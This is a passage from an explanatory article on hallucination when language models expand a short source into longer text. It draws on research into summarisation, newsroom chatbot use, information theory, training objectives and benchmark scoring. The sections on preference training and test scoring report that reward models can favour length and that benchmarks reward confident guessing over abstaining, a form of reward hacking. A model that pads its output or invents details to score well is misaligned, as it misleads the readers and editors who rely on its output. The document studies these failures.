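# Hallucination when a language model must write more than its source contains

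## Writing more than the source says

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can rework a text that a user pastes in. Researchers have studied this ability largely through summarising. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, define summarising as producing a shorter version of a document while keeping its information content. A summary leaves things out, and every fact it needs is already in the document.

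Expansion means producing a text that is longer or more detailed than its source, the document the user gives the model to work from. For example, a model might turn a company's four-paragraph press release into a feature article, or a short news story into the script for a ten-minute podcast. The model can add some length safely by explaining a technical term or spelling out what a figure implies. But feature articles usually contain quotations, named people and some history, and if the press release has none of these, the model may invent them, which researchers call hallucination.

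Maynez and colleagues contrast summarising with open-ended generation, such as continuing a story from its opening lines, where a model has to make up the rest of the plot. Expansion falls between the two, because the user wants text as long and detailed as open-ended writing but as reliable as a summary.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the prompt (the user's instructions and the source text) and what it has written so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it and repeats the step. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model on an enormous amount of text until it predicts the next token well. A name in the finished article may therefore come from the source text or from patterns learned in training, and it looks the same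 either way. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research, adds that this kind of training favours coherent text that suits its context over accurate text, and that models also absorb false statements and fiction.

### Faithfulness, factuality and two kinds of hallucination

Faithfulness is a model output's agreement with the source text, while factuality is its agreement with the world, and an output can have one without the other. For example, if a press release says a company was founded in 1987 when the correct year is 1978, a model that repeats 1987 is faithful but factually wrong. If it writes 1978 instead, it gets the fact right but departs from its source.

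Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which a reader can neither confirm nor refute from it. Their examples come from a short passage about vaccines. The passage states that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, so a summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. It also mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started, but not where, so a summary that says China has started trials contains an extrinsic hallucination.

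A reader can catch the wrong Ebola date by checking the source text, but has to look elsewhere to check the sentence about China. Most problems in expansion are of this second kind. A plainer name for it is an unsupported addition, meaning a claim in the output that the source text neither states nor implies, whether or not it is true. A claim here is one separately checkable statement (research papers often use the term "atomic fact"), so a sentence can contain several. For example, "Ruth Hale opened the clinic in 2009 with a council grant" gives a founder, a date and a funder, and a model could have found one of them in the source and added the other two.

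Unsupported additions can be true. Maynez and colleagues tested several systems on a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article did not mention the year of the election. One model correctly added "2016", as had the journalist who wrote the BBC's one-sentence introduction. In the same sentence, and just as fluently, the model called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and wrote that he was seeking to stand for Labour.

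In that study, human judges found over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations erroneous. The systems were very small by today's standards, though, and those with more general training beforehand got a larger share of their additions right.

Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that improve a summary and agree with background knowledge; they point out that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. Ji and colleagues acknowledge the benefit but report that in most of the literature, researchers treat such additions with caution because nobody can verify them from the source. The risk of error also depends on what the model adds. A model may well have learned the year of a London election, which appears in thousands of documents, and an editor can quickly look it up. But a model can be right only by luck about what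 a fire chief told a reporter on the phone last Tuesday, because that appears in none of the documents it learned from.

Researchers don't all use these terms the same way. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for output with no grounding in the model's training data, so a model that misremembers something from Wikipedia commits an extrinsic hallucination even when it was given no source text. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes, the choice of definition directly affects what a benchmark measures, so two hallucination rates may measure very different things. The older definition, which compares output with the source text, is the useful one for expansion.

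### What a published article leaves out

The source text in an expansion task is often a news article or press release, which is already a condensed version of a reporting record. The reporting record is everything the writer gathered before writing, including interview transcripts, notes, documents and checks.

Suppose a local paper reports, in a few sentences, that a primary school has closed its gym because of a cracked roof beam. The reporter may have recorded a forty-minute interview with the engineer, heard a parent's theory that last winter's flood caused the crack and the engineer's reasons for rejecting it, spoken to a head teacher who was unsure when staff first noticed the damage, and called the council to confirm the closing date. The article leaves all of this out, so readers learn only about the beam and the closure and can't see how the reporter checked each fact.

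People interviewed by journalists notice how much of what they said is left out. For *Disseminating Research News in HCI*, Smith, Nevarez and Zhu (2020) talked to 12 researchers in human-computer interaction about press coverage of their work. Their interviews with journalists had lasted from about five minutes to over an hour. One researcher recalled talking for "a half-hour, 45 minutes" and seeing a single sentence come out of it. Another recalled telling a reporter that terms of service seldom hide anything very bad, but the article listed the horrible things that can happen to people who skip them and left out all the hedging. These are the researchers' recollections, and the study did not include the journalists' side.

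Counts of published stories fit the anecdotes. *The association between quality measures of medical university press releases* (Winters, Larsson and colleagues, 2019) compared 170 press releases from medical universities in five countries with the 496 news stories that followed. The main conclusions of the research appeared in 96% of the stories, the control group in 36%, the most important limitations in 21%, and the source of funding in 7%.

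Human writers rarely supply what their source text omits. When a press release mentioned a study's limitations, on average 48% of the resulting stories mentioned them too, compared with 11% when the release left them out. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices, proposing that some releases include a statement on whether the evidence could show cause and effect. About 20% of news carried such a statement if the final release had one, and practically none did otherwise. That comparison is only correlational, because the offices could refuse the proposals and some added caveats unprompted. When releases were compared by random assignment, 15% of news carried a statement if one had been proposed for the release and 10% if not, a difference that could be due to chance. A journalist with a thin press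 release can phone the scientist or read the paper, but a model given only the release cannot.

It is also hard to tell from a news article how the reporter knows something. *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (2023) applied an automatic attribution system to 9,051 news documents and found that articles typically attribute only about half of their sentences to a source. The rest include explanation, analysis and prediction. The reporter might have based any one of those sentences on a document, a second witness or only general knowledge.

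A model whose only source is the article can't tell what was left out or why. If the article doesn't mention a flood, perhaps nobody raised the idea, an editor cut it for space, or the engineer ruled it out. A model asked for a longer version with background on the cause might well add that water damage can weaken a roof, since articles about cracked beams often mention something similar. It would then be adding back an explanation that the reporter had good reason to leave out.

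### How common the task is

Newsrooms rarely let outsiders watch them use a chatbot, but *Developing Story* (Brigham, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found an early record in WildChat, a public collection of 650,000 conversations. WildChat's compilers gathered these by offering people free access to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of the users were staff of two news agencies, one a local outlet in southern California and the other covering a small Mediterranean country. The study confirmed this by matching chatbot output to 111 articles on the agencies' websites.

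The conversations contained 148 relevant exchanges, 83% of them requests to write an article. Across all the exchanges the journalists supplied 182 pieces of material:

| Material given to the model | Number |
|---|---|
| Draft, or material of unknown origin | 48 |
| Press release | 34 |
| Another outlet's article | 33 |
| Interview transcript or written answers | 16 |
| Official report | 14 |
| Event posting | 12 |
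| An organisation's website | 9 |
| The agency's own earlier article | 9 |
| Email | 5 |
| Social media post | 2 |

Interviews, the item on this list closest to a reporting record, made up about 9% of the material. Well over half was text that someone outside the agency had already published. Some of it, such as an event posting or an "About" page, must have contained little information for a news article. One user told the model to write a new article from another outlet's story and "do not make it obvious you are taking information from them".

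The agencies then published much of what the model wrote. Brigham and colleagues measured the overlap with a version of ROUGE-L that takes the longest sequence of words that the model's draft and the published article share in the same order, and divides its length by the length of the draft. The median score was 0.62, where 1 would mean that the article contained the whole draft. Most of the California agency's matched articles appeared the day after the conversation, and most of the other agency's appeared the same day. With so little rewriting, an unsupported addition in the draft had a fair chance of reaching readers.

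The study is limited as evidence about expansion. The researchers documented the conditions for hallucination, but they did not compare the length of each draft with its input or check the drafts for invented material. The study also covers only two agencies and models that are now long out of date. Its sample is not random, because the search began with conversations that contained several types of personal information.

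In a later and broader study, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI detector over 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. A detector works on the finished text, so these figures don't show what the writers gave the model. Readers could seldom find out either, because only seven of 200 flagged articles that the researchers examined by hand disclosed the use of AI.

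By late 2026, some publishers in the US, Canada, Croatia and Italy were using AI systems to research, write and fact-check (Kahn, 2026, *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*). Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* covers a company that lets one-person newsrooms automate their writing, publishing and marketing. One person has little time for interviews, so much of the source material presumably comes from press releases and event notices.

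Automated news writing does not always require a system to write more than its source contains. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, reports that RuntimeWire, an American outlet, published a story about six minutes after its founder fed the system a transcript from Black Hat, a security conference. The transcript was probably longer than the story, which makes the task closer to summarising.

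Podcast scripts are a purer case of expansion. A news story that takes two minutes to read aloud has to fill a much longer conversation between hosts, who need reactions, transitions and things to explain to each other. The Washington Post has offered AI-made podcasts based on its journalism. Reports written from notes raise the same problem. A social worker may have six lines of notes from a home visit and must fill a two-page form. Because the social worker made the visit, they can remove an invented detail if they read the draft closely enough to notice it.

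## How much a source text can support

A newspaper brief about a closed school gym contains only a small part of what the reporter learned. A model can turn the brief into a podcast script of any length, but the script can't contain more information about the reporting than the brief and the model's training do. Information theory, the mathematical study of how much one thing reveals about another, makes this limit precise.

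### The data processing inequality

Let R be the reporting record, S the source text, M the model with everything it learned in training, and Y the output. Mutual information, written I(R;Y), measures how much reading Y reduces uncertainty about R on average. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A vertical bar means "given", so I(R;Y|M) is how much someone who already knows everything in M learns about R, on average, from reading Y.

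If Y depends on R only through S and M, then

I(R;Y|M) ≤ I(R;S|M)

In words, the output reveals no more about the reporting, beyond what the model already knew, than the source text does. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a set of lecture notes, proves in general. The proof splits up what S and Y together reveal about R in two ways:

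I(R;S|M) + I(R;Y|S,M) = I(R;Y|M) + I(R;S|Y,M)

The term I(R;Y|S,M) is the information about the record that the output would add for someone who already had both the source text and the model's knowledge. It is zero because the model never saw the rest of the record. The last term, I(R;S|Y,M), can't be negative because it is a mutual information. So I(R;Y|M) is at most I(R;S|M).

For example, suppose the council told the reporter when the gym would reopen, and the date could be the Monday or the Thursday of any of four weeks, all eight equally likely. Identifying the date takes three bits, and a brief that gives only the week supplies two. If the model adds "Thursday" to the script, the script sounds more informative than the brief, but the model picked the day at random and will be right half the time, so the listener still has two bits. The inequality therefore doesn't limit how long or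 specific Y can be, and a script can have a name, a date and a quotation in every line.

The assumption about Y holds in the usual case, where a user pastes in a brief and asks for a script. It fails if the model can search for the reporter's other material. If the user adds details from memory, those details become part of S and the limit rises.

Models can also convey less than this limit allows. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) applies the same inequality inside a model, where the output can never contain more information about the right answer than the internal state does. When the output contains much less, the model gets wrong something that its internal state encodes. A model may therefore misstate even a fact that the source states plainly.

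*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a theoretical paper, observes that a model doesn't need to hallucinate when the prompt contains the facts, as in summarising. At the other extreme, it gives a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which a model can hardly continue without making up names.

### From 150 words to 900

An invented example shows the size of the gap. A 150-word brief about the gym holds 15 claims, one for every 10 words. A user asks for a 900-word script, about six minutes of speech. At the same density the script needs 90 claims, so 75 have to come from outside the brief. Suppose restatement, valid inference and reliable general knowledge cover 30 of those:

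| Where the script's claims come from | Number |
|---|---|
| The brief | 15 |
| Restating the brief | 10 |
| Valid inferences from the brief | 5 |
| Reliable general knowledge, including explanations of terms | 15 |
| No legitimate source | 45 |
| Total | 90 |

The model can omit the last 45 and deliver a shorter or thinner script, or it can guess them.

One claim per 10 words is a reasonable assumption. *LAQuer* (2025) counted an average of 2.6 facts per sentence. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) has 4,956 claims in 2,907 sentences, or about 1.7 per sentence. If sentences average 20 words, the model would have to find between 64 and 98 claims instead of 75. These counts are approximate because people and programs split sentences into claims differently. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography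 ranged from 20.2 to 32.9 depending on the method.

The result depends heavily on how dense the script has to be. At one claim per 20 words, a 900-word script needs only 45 claims. The brief supplies 15 and legitimate additions supply the other 30, so the model doesn't have to guess. Greetings, jokes and reactions between hosts can make a script this sparse, though listeners may notice how little it tells them.

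### Filling the space without guessing

Restating the brief is the safest way to add length. One host can announce that the gym has closed, and the other can repeat it in different words at the end. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite abstracts of medical reviews for lay readers. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote for a general reader, the abstract supported 97.6% of the claims that simplified its content. But listeners will tolerate only a limited amount of repetition, because they learn nothing new from it.

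A script can also explain terms, for example by saying what a load-bearing beam does. *Dancing Between Success and Failure* (2023), a framework for evaluating simplified text, accepts additions that are meaningful, relevant and correct, including general knowledge the audience lacks. *Elaborative Simplification* (2020) cites earlier evidence that such explanations help language learners and other readers.

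Human experts add a lot of explanation when they write for the public. For *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), annotators with biomedical degrees examined 200 plain-language summaries of medical reviews, written by the reviews' own authors. They classed 44% of the sentences as explanations that went beyond simplifying the abstract, and 66% of those could not be checked directly against it. Of the 1,213 explanatory sentences, only 82 were definitions, while 512 described methods or results. Because the authors had done the review, they could write about methods and results that the abstract left out, but a model with only the abstract would have to guess them.

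Models are less reliable when they explain than when they restate. Chan and colleagues checked explanatory claims against five passages retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical research. The passages supported 64.2% of GPT-5.2's explanations, and 50.9% when the model tailored its summary to a profile of the reader. The other explanations weren't necessarily false, since five short passages can't cover everything. In *FactPICO* (2024), 31.3% of the older GPT-4's additions to medical summaries were non-factual.

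Valid inferences are safer because the source text implies them. If the brief says the school has 240 pupils in eight classes, the script can say the average class has 30. If the gym closed on 3 March for six weeks, the script can say it should reopen in mid-April.

A calculation like this adds no information by the standard measures of information theory. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that those measures miss something because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, and AlphaZero reached superhuman play from the rules of its games alone. For anyone with limited time or computing power, working something out can produce information they could not otherwise have used, and a listener who would never have done the sum does learn the class size. But if a brief leaves out what the engineer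 said about last winter's flood, no amount of computation can recover it from that brief. A short brief also supports few valid inferences, and a model can easily move from those to statements that are only likely, such as that the head teacher was worried.

Finally, the script can say what is unknown, for instance that the brief gives no cause for the crack. Listeners may find one or two such statements useful, but a script with 45 of them would be absurd.

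Admitting ignorance is harder when the model relies on its own memory, because it must identify which of its recollections are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that a model's confidence can match its accuracy on average and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In their simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. They suggest that models should express their uncertainty instead of either answering without qualification or declining to answer.

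Their proposal concerns short factual questions, and it applies to only part of an expanded text. A hedge is appropriate when the model half remembers the date the school was built, but "The engineer probably blamed the weather" still attributes to the engineer a view that nobody reported.

### What the model already knows

The estimate of 15 claims from general knowledge may be too low, because a capable model knows far more than any brief contains. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it got roughly 12% wrong. A model like this can describe how roof beams fail and how engineers inspect them. For a story about a famous company or a national policy, it might fill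 most of the gap with accurate background.

A model is likely to have less background knowledge to draw on for a local story. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, many of them obscure. They asked each model about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English, and counted a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Reasoning at length before answering barely helped. For one model, it raised the share of facts reliably answered correctly in Arabic from 6.5% to 9.0%.

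According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), accuracy on rare facts rises log-linearly with model size, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of percentage points. But size doesn't guarantee exact recall. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) distinguish facts missing from a model's training data from facts that were in the data but that the model, with its finite memory, could store only approximately. For example, a model might correctly date a school to the 1960s but get the year wrong.

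An editor can't settle such doubts by asking a second model. Aijaz and colleagues compared which facts were unknown to models from different developers. In each pair of models, between 75% and 91% of the facts unknown to at least one were unknown to both. Some overlap was inevitable because each model missed so many facts, but every pair overlapped more than chance would produce.

A model that had memorized everything ever published would still lack the reporter's interview with the engineer, and it would lack yesterday's closure if its training ended last month. The inequality allows for this by limiting the information about R in the model and its output together to what the model already held plus what S adds. The model may already hold a lot of public background, but for an unpublished interview it has only information about what such interviews are usually like.

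### How guesses compound

Suppose the model guesses all 45 of the missing claims, each guess has a probability of 0.8 of being true, and the guesses are independent, so whether one is true doesn't affect the others. The probability that all of them are true is 0.8 to the 45th power, which is about 0.004%, or one script in 23,000. If each guess has a probability of 0.99, the probability rises to about 64%, so more than a third of scripts still contain at least one false claim. For a 95% chance of an entirely true script, each guess would need a probability of about 0.999.

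The calculation simplifies by treating errors as independent. If the model names the wrong repair firm, whatever it adds about the firm's director and past projects will probably be wrong too. When errors cluster like this, more scripts are free of errors than the calculation predicts, and the rest contain more errors each.

If each of the 45 guesses has an 80% chance of being right, a script will contain nine false claims on average, whether or not the errors cluster. At 99%, the average is just under one false claim for every two scripts. Even 80% would be high for details of an interview the model has never seen. To find the nine false claims, an editor would have to work out which of the script's 90 claims were guesses, then check all 45 against something other than the brief.

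## How training teaches models to add unsupported detail

When a model runs out of material for a 900-word script, it could stop early or leave the details vague, but training often pushes it to guess. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, then adjust it towards responses that people prefer and that score well on tests. Each stage can reward a specific guess more than an omission.

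### Imitating writers who knew more

The effect is easiest to see in systems that learn from pairs of texts, such as an article and its summary. Researchers call the human-written half of each pair the reference. Source-reference divergence occurs when the reference contains information missing from the source. For instance, a one-line notice that Hillside Primary has closed its gym might be paired with the reference "Hillside Primary closed its gym on Monday after caretaker Tom Reed spotted a crack." The notice doesn't include the day or the caretaker's name, which the writer learned by phoning the school.

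In training, the model receives the notice and predicts the reference one token at a time. An algorithm then adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, S; θ)

Here S is the source, yₜ is the token at position t in the reference, θ is the model's adjustable numbers, and the sum runs over every token in the reference. The loss falls when the model gives higher probability to the tokens the human wrote. If the model gives "caretaker" a probability of 0.01, that token adds 4.6 to the loss, but at 0.5 it adds only 0.7. The formula has no term for whether S supports a token, so training raises the probability of "caretaker" as well as "gym", which the notice does support. Maynez and colleagues write that this objective "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful".

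The model can't work out Tom Reed's name from the notice, but it can learn how often such texts name someone. Suppose that in 600 of 1,000 similar pairs, the reference names the person who found the fault because its writer knew the name, but the source doesn't include it. The average loss is lowest when the model gives a 60% probability to naming someone and divides it among plausible names. About 60% of the outputs will then name a person if the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and all of them will if it always takes the likelier option.

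Reference texts diverge from their sources partly because of how researchers assemble large datasets. WikiBio, for example, pairs the fact box in a Wikipedia biography with the article's first sentence. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) found that 62% of those sentences contain information absent from the box. Ji and colleagues add that divergence is inherent in some tasks, such as casual conversation, where a good reply often introduces a new fact.

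### Early evidence from basketball and the BBC

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, trained models to write basketball reports from tables of statistics. They paired about 4,900 reports by professional writers with tables for the same games, which averaged 628 entries each. A program checked the models' output by extracting statements such as "Miami Heat, 95 points" and looking them up in the table. The best model got 71.8% of these statements right, compared with 99.3% for a simple template that slotted numbers into fixed sentences.

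One model wrote that the Utah Jazz had beaten the Houston Rockets in Salt Lake City, then wrote that the Rockets had won "in front of their home crowd". The table contained nothing about a crowd, but the phrase is common in sports writing. Many of the other errors were swapped statistics, so the 28% error rate covers more than added detail. Even so, the best model scored 14.5 and the template 6.8 on BLEU, the standard test of the time, which counts word sequences shared with the human report.

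Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, estimated that only about 60% of the content in the human reports corresponded to table entries. In a sample of 30 reports, 44% of the unsupported items concerned history, such as a player's career high, and 21% concerned the teams' schedules. The journalists had drawn on their own expertise and on sources that Wang describes as often hard to trace.

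News summaries showed the same pattern. Maynez and colleagues studied XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles that uses each article's introductory sentence, written by a journalist, as the reference summary. This sentence often gives a name or date that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. For 500 articles, three annotators checked the journalist's sentence and summaries by four models against the rest of the article. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one word in common as unsupported or contradicted.

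| Writer | Any hallucination | Extrinsic (not in the article) | Intrinsic (misrepresents the article) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalists | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% |
| Four models | 73.1–79.3% | 63.3–71.5% | 16.9–19.9% |

The journalists' additions were presumably true, since they knew the story, whereas most of the models' additions were false. The models added material almost as often as the references they had learned from, which is what imitation would produce. But they also misrepresented the article more than twice as often as the journalists did, and divergence between sources and references can't easily explain that. Ji and colleagues report that hallucination persists even in datasets with very little divergence. They also attribute it to models misreading the source or relying on remembered facts over the source.

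Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in larger models, including Meta's Llama 2. They sorted test items into five groups by divergence and found that all six models became less consistent as divergence rose. This is weak evidence about training, because the researchers varied the test items and not the training data. They also generally judged consistency against the reference, so a model that kept strictly to its source would lose marks wherever the reference contained extra facts.

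### Pretraining on finished articles

Today's general-purpose models can write an article without having trained on pairs of sources and articles. They learn mostly in pretraining, where they predict the text of a vast number of documents. The loss is the same as before but without S. A news story in the training data may quote a fire chief and recount the history of a building, but the reporter's recordings and notes are rarely public, so they seldom appear in the data. The model learns that news articles contain named sources, quotations and background, but has little chance to learn that each of these came from a phone call or a document. This is an inference from how pretraining works, and it applies even if nobody pairs a source with a divergent reference. The nearest evidence is Wang's finding that professional reports draw heavily on material their readers can't trace.

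Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why pretraining produces false statements even if every training document is true. To write only valid statements, a model must in effect distinguish valid statements from plausible errors. The researchers turn a model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then test the classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that

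share of errors in the model's writing ≳ 2 × the classifier's error rate

The symbol ≳ leaves out correction terms. These are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models.

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's statistical method for estimating how many things remain unseen from the number seen only once.

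A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text very poorly.

### Whether preference training rewards length

After pretraining, developers usually collect people's judgments about which of two responses is better. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that reward models may learn to treat length as a sign of thoroughness, and so favour longer responses even when the extra text has no substance.

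*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2024) in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary preference training. Models that grade other models can also favor long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research in which GPT-4 preferred the long answer even when it was wrong and the short one was right.

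Newer reward models may not share this preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five reward models chose the correct answer to school maths problems. An older model, DeBERTa, chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct answer was the long one and 50% when it was the short one. The four newer models chose correctly 56% to 71% of the time when the correct answer was long and 75% to 85% when it was short. Maths problems have definite answers, however, so this result may not apply to feature articles, where readers may well expect more elaboration.

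A model can satisfy a preference for length by repeating itself, without inventing anything. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says only that longer responses can score higher without being more accurate or faithful. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further and argues, from theory rather than measurement, that rewarding verbosity and confidence over accuracy will push a model towards detailed fabrications.

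When a user asks a model to expand a text, they have often already set the length, so a judge's preference for detail probably matters more than a preference for length. Suppose one 900-word script about the gym quotes a named engineer whom the model invented, and another fills the time with small talk. A judge who hasn't seen the reporting record can't tell that the engineer is invented, and could easily prefer the first script.

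### Why test scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that models keep guessing after pretraining because developers optimise them for tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore wins whenever p is above zero, even at the 1-in-365 odds of a random birthday. The proposed remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the confidence threshold t in the instructions. The average score for a guess is then

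p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, each error costs three points. (The paper prints two, but its own formula gives three.)

The choice of scoring can reverse a ranking. Imagine two models that take a test of 1,000 questions. Both know 600 of the answers, and on the other 400 their best guess has a 20% chance of being right. One always guesses and the other abstains when unsure:

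| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score at three points per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 680 | 320 | 0 | 680 | −280 |
| Abstains when unsure | 600 | 0 | 400 | 600 | 600 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, and its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" may rate below a fair answer containing hallucinations. Some newer tests do penalise errors. On the recall benchmark AA-Omniscience, for instance, guessing raises the expected net score only when confidence is above 50%.

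The theory fits expansion less well. A writer abstains by leaving something out, which makes the article shorter or vaguer. One of the nine benchmarks, IFEval, uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions such as a minimum word count, so a response would fail if the model left out unsupported detail and fell short of the minimum. For long texts, Kalai and colleagues count any response with at least one falsehood as an error, though they say it would be natural to consider degrees of error. If a test scored articles that way, a model that had already made one doubtful claim would lose nothing by adding more.

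Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining, while other writers have argued that it is inevitable whatever the scoring. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a database and a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it couldn't write a podcast script. Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors, said in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. However, the paper cites proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

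According to the paper, a model that can search for answers will sometimes find nothing useful, and the usual scoring still rewards it for guessing when that happens.

In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructing GPT-4o to abstain when evidence was lacking eliminated its hallucinations on a 50-item test, but the model also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered. The test was small and GPT-4o is now an old model, but Yona and colleagues' simulation showed the same trade-off.

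Another weakness is that the case against current scoring rests on an argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues prove which strategy is best and survey the benchmarks, but they don't train models under different scoring rules and compare them. *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language version published by their employer, OpenAI, reports that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models. Developers had evidently made progress while most benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining.

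### Repairing the training data

If divergent references teach models to add facts, removing those facts should help. The simplest fix is to score each training pair for unsupported content and discard the worst. Ji and colleagues point out that this also discards good material, because most divergent references are partly faithful. If the 500 sampled articles are typical, discarding every pair with an unsupported word would leave about 52,000 of XSum's 226,711 pairs.

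Researchers can instead cut the unsupported parts and keep the rest. When Wang did this to an enlarged set of basketball reports, their average length fell from 334 tokens to 206. Three models trained on the trimmed reports wrote shorter reports, and their factual precision rose by 2.7 percentage points on average. Wang concluded that the writing remained fluent, but one model's reports were formulaic, with nearly every sentence giving the score and then declaring one team "the superior shooters". Its reports had a similar pattern before the trimming.

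Wang also added missing statistics to the tables, but this raised the share of numbers in the reports that matched a table entry only from 72% to 74%. The new entries were totals and differences that a program could calculate from existing statistics, while much of what the journalists had added came from outside the game.

The most direct test on large language models comes from medicine. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two sixth-year medical students check 100 summaries, written by doctors for patients leaving hospital, against one section of the hospital notes. The students found 286 unsupported or incorrect facts. The doctors could draw on other records or on things they had never written down, so most of these facts weren't mistakes on their part. The researchers then removed or replaced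 the facts and trained Llama 2 separately on the original and cleaned versions.

Training on the cleaned summaries reduced hallucinations from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary. The number of important facts the model left out barely changed, from 3.77 to 3.73, and the summaries stayed about the same length. Medical jargon rose from 1.05 to 1.68 terms per summary, which may have made the text slightly harder for patients to read. In one example, the model trained on the original summaries wrote that a patient should take 1,000 mg of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day, a dose the notes did not support. The model trained on the cleaned summaries wrote that the same patient should continue the existing medication, but it also wrongly recommended antibiotics at home.

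GPT-4 produced 0.70 hallucinations per summary when its prompt included just five original example summaries, 0.40 with five cleaned ones and 0.45 with no examples. Each figure comes from only 20 summaries, and the researchers call the difference between original and cleaned examples marginal. If the difference is real, editors who paste published articles into a prompt to show a model the house style could get more hallucinations, because those articles also contain facts from reporting that the model can't see.

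This study varied the training data and held the task constant, so it provides much stronger evidence than the earlier comparisons that divergence plays a causal role. It also shows that the repair is laborious, since each annotator needed 36 hours to label the 100 summaries and resolve disagreements. Pretraining data would be even harder to clean, because a news article in it comes with no source text to check the quotations against.

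## What happens when the requested length exceeds the known facts

If training rewards guessing, a model should make more mistakes when a user asks for more words on the same subject. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this happens. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* by changing only the requested length. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, some obscure, and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The model wrote about each subject at roughly 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. A scoring program called BAFE then split each text into claims and looked for support for each claim on Wikipedia, then on Google if it found none.

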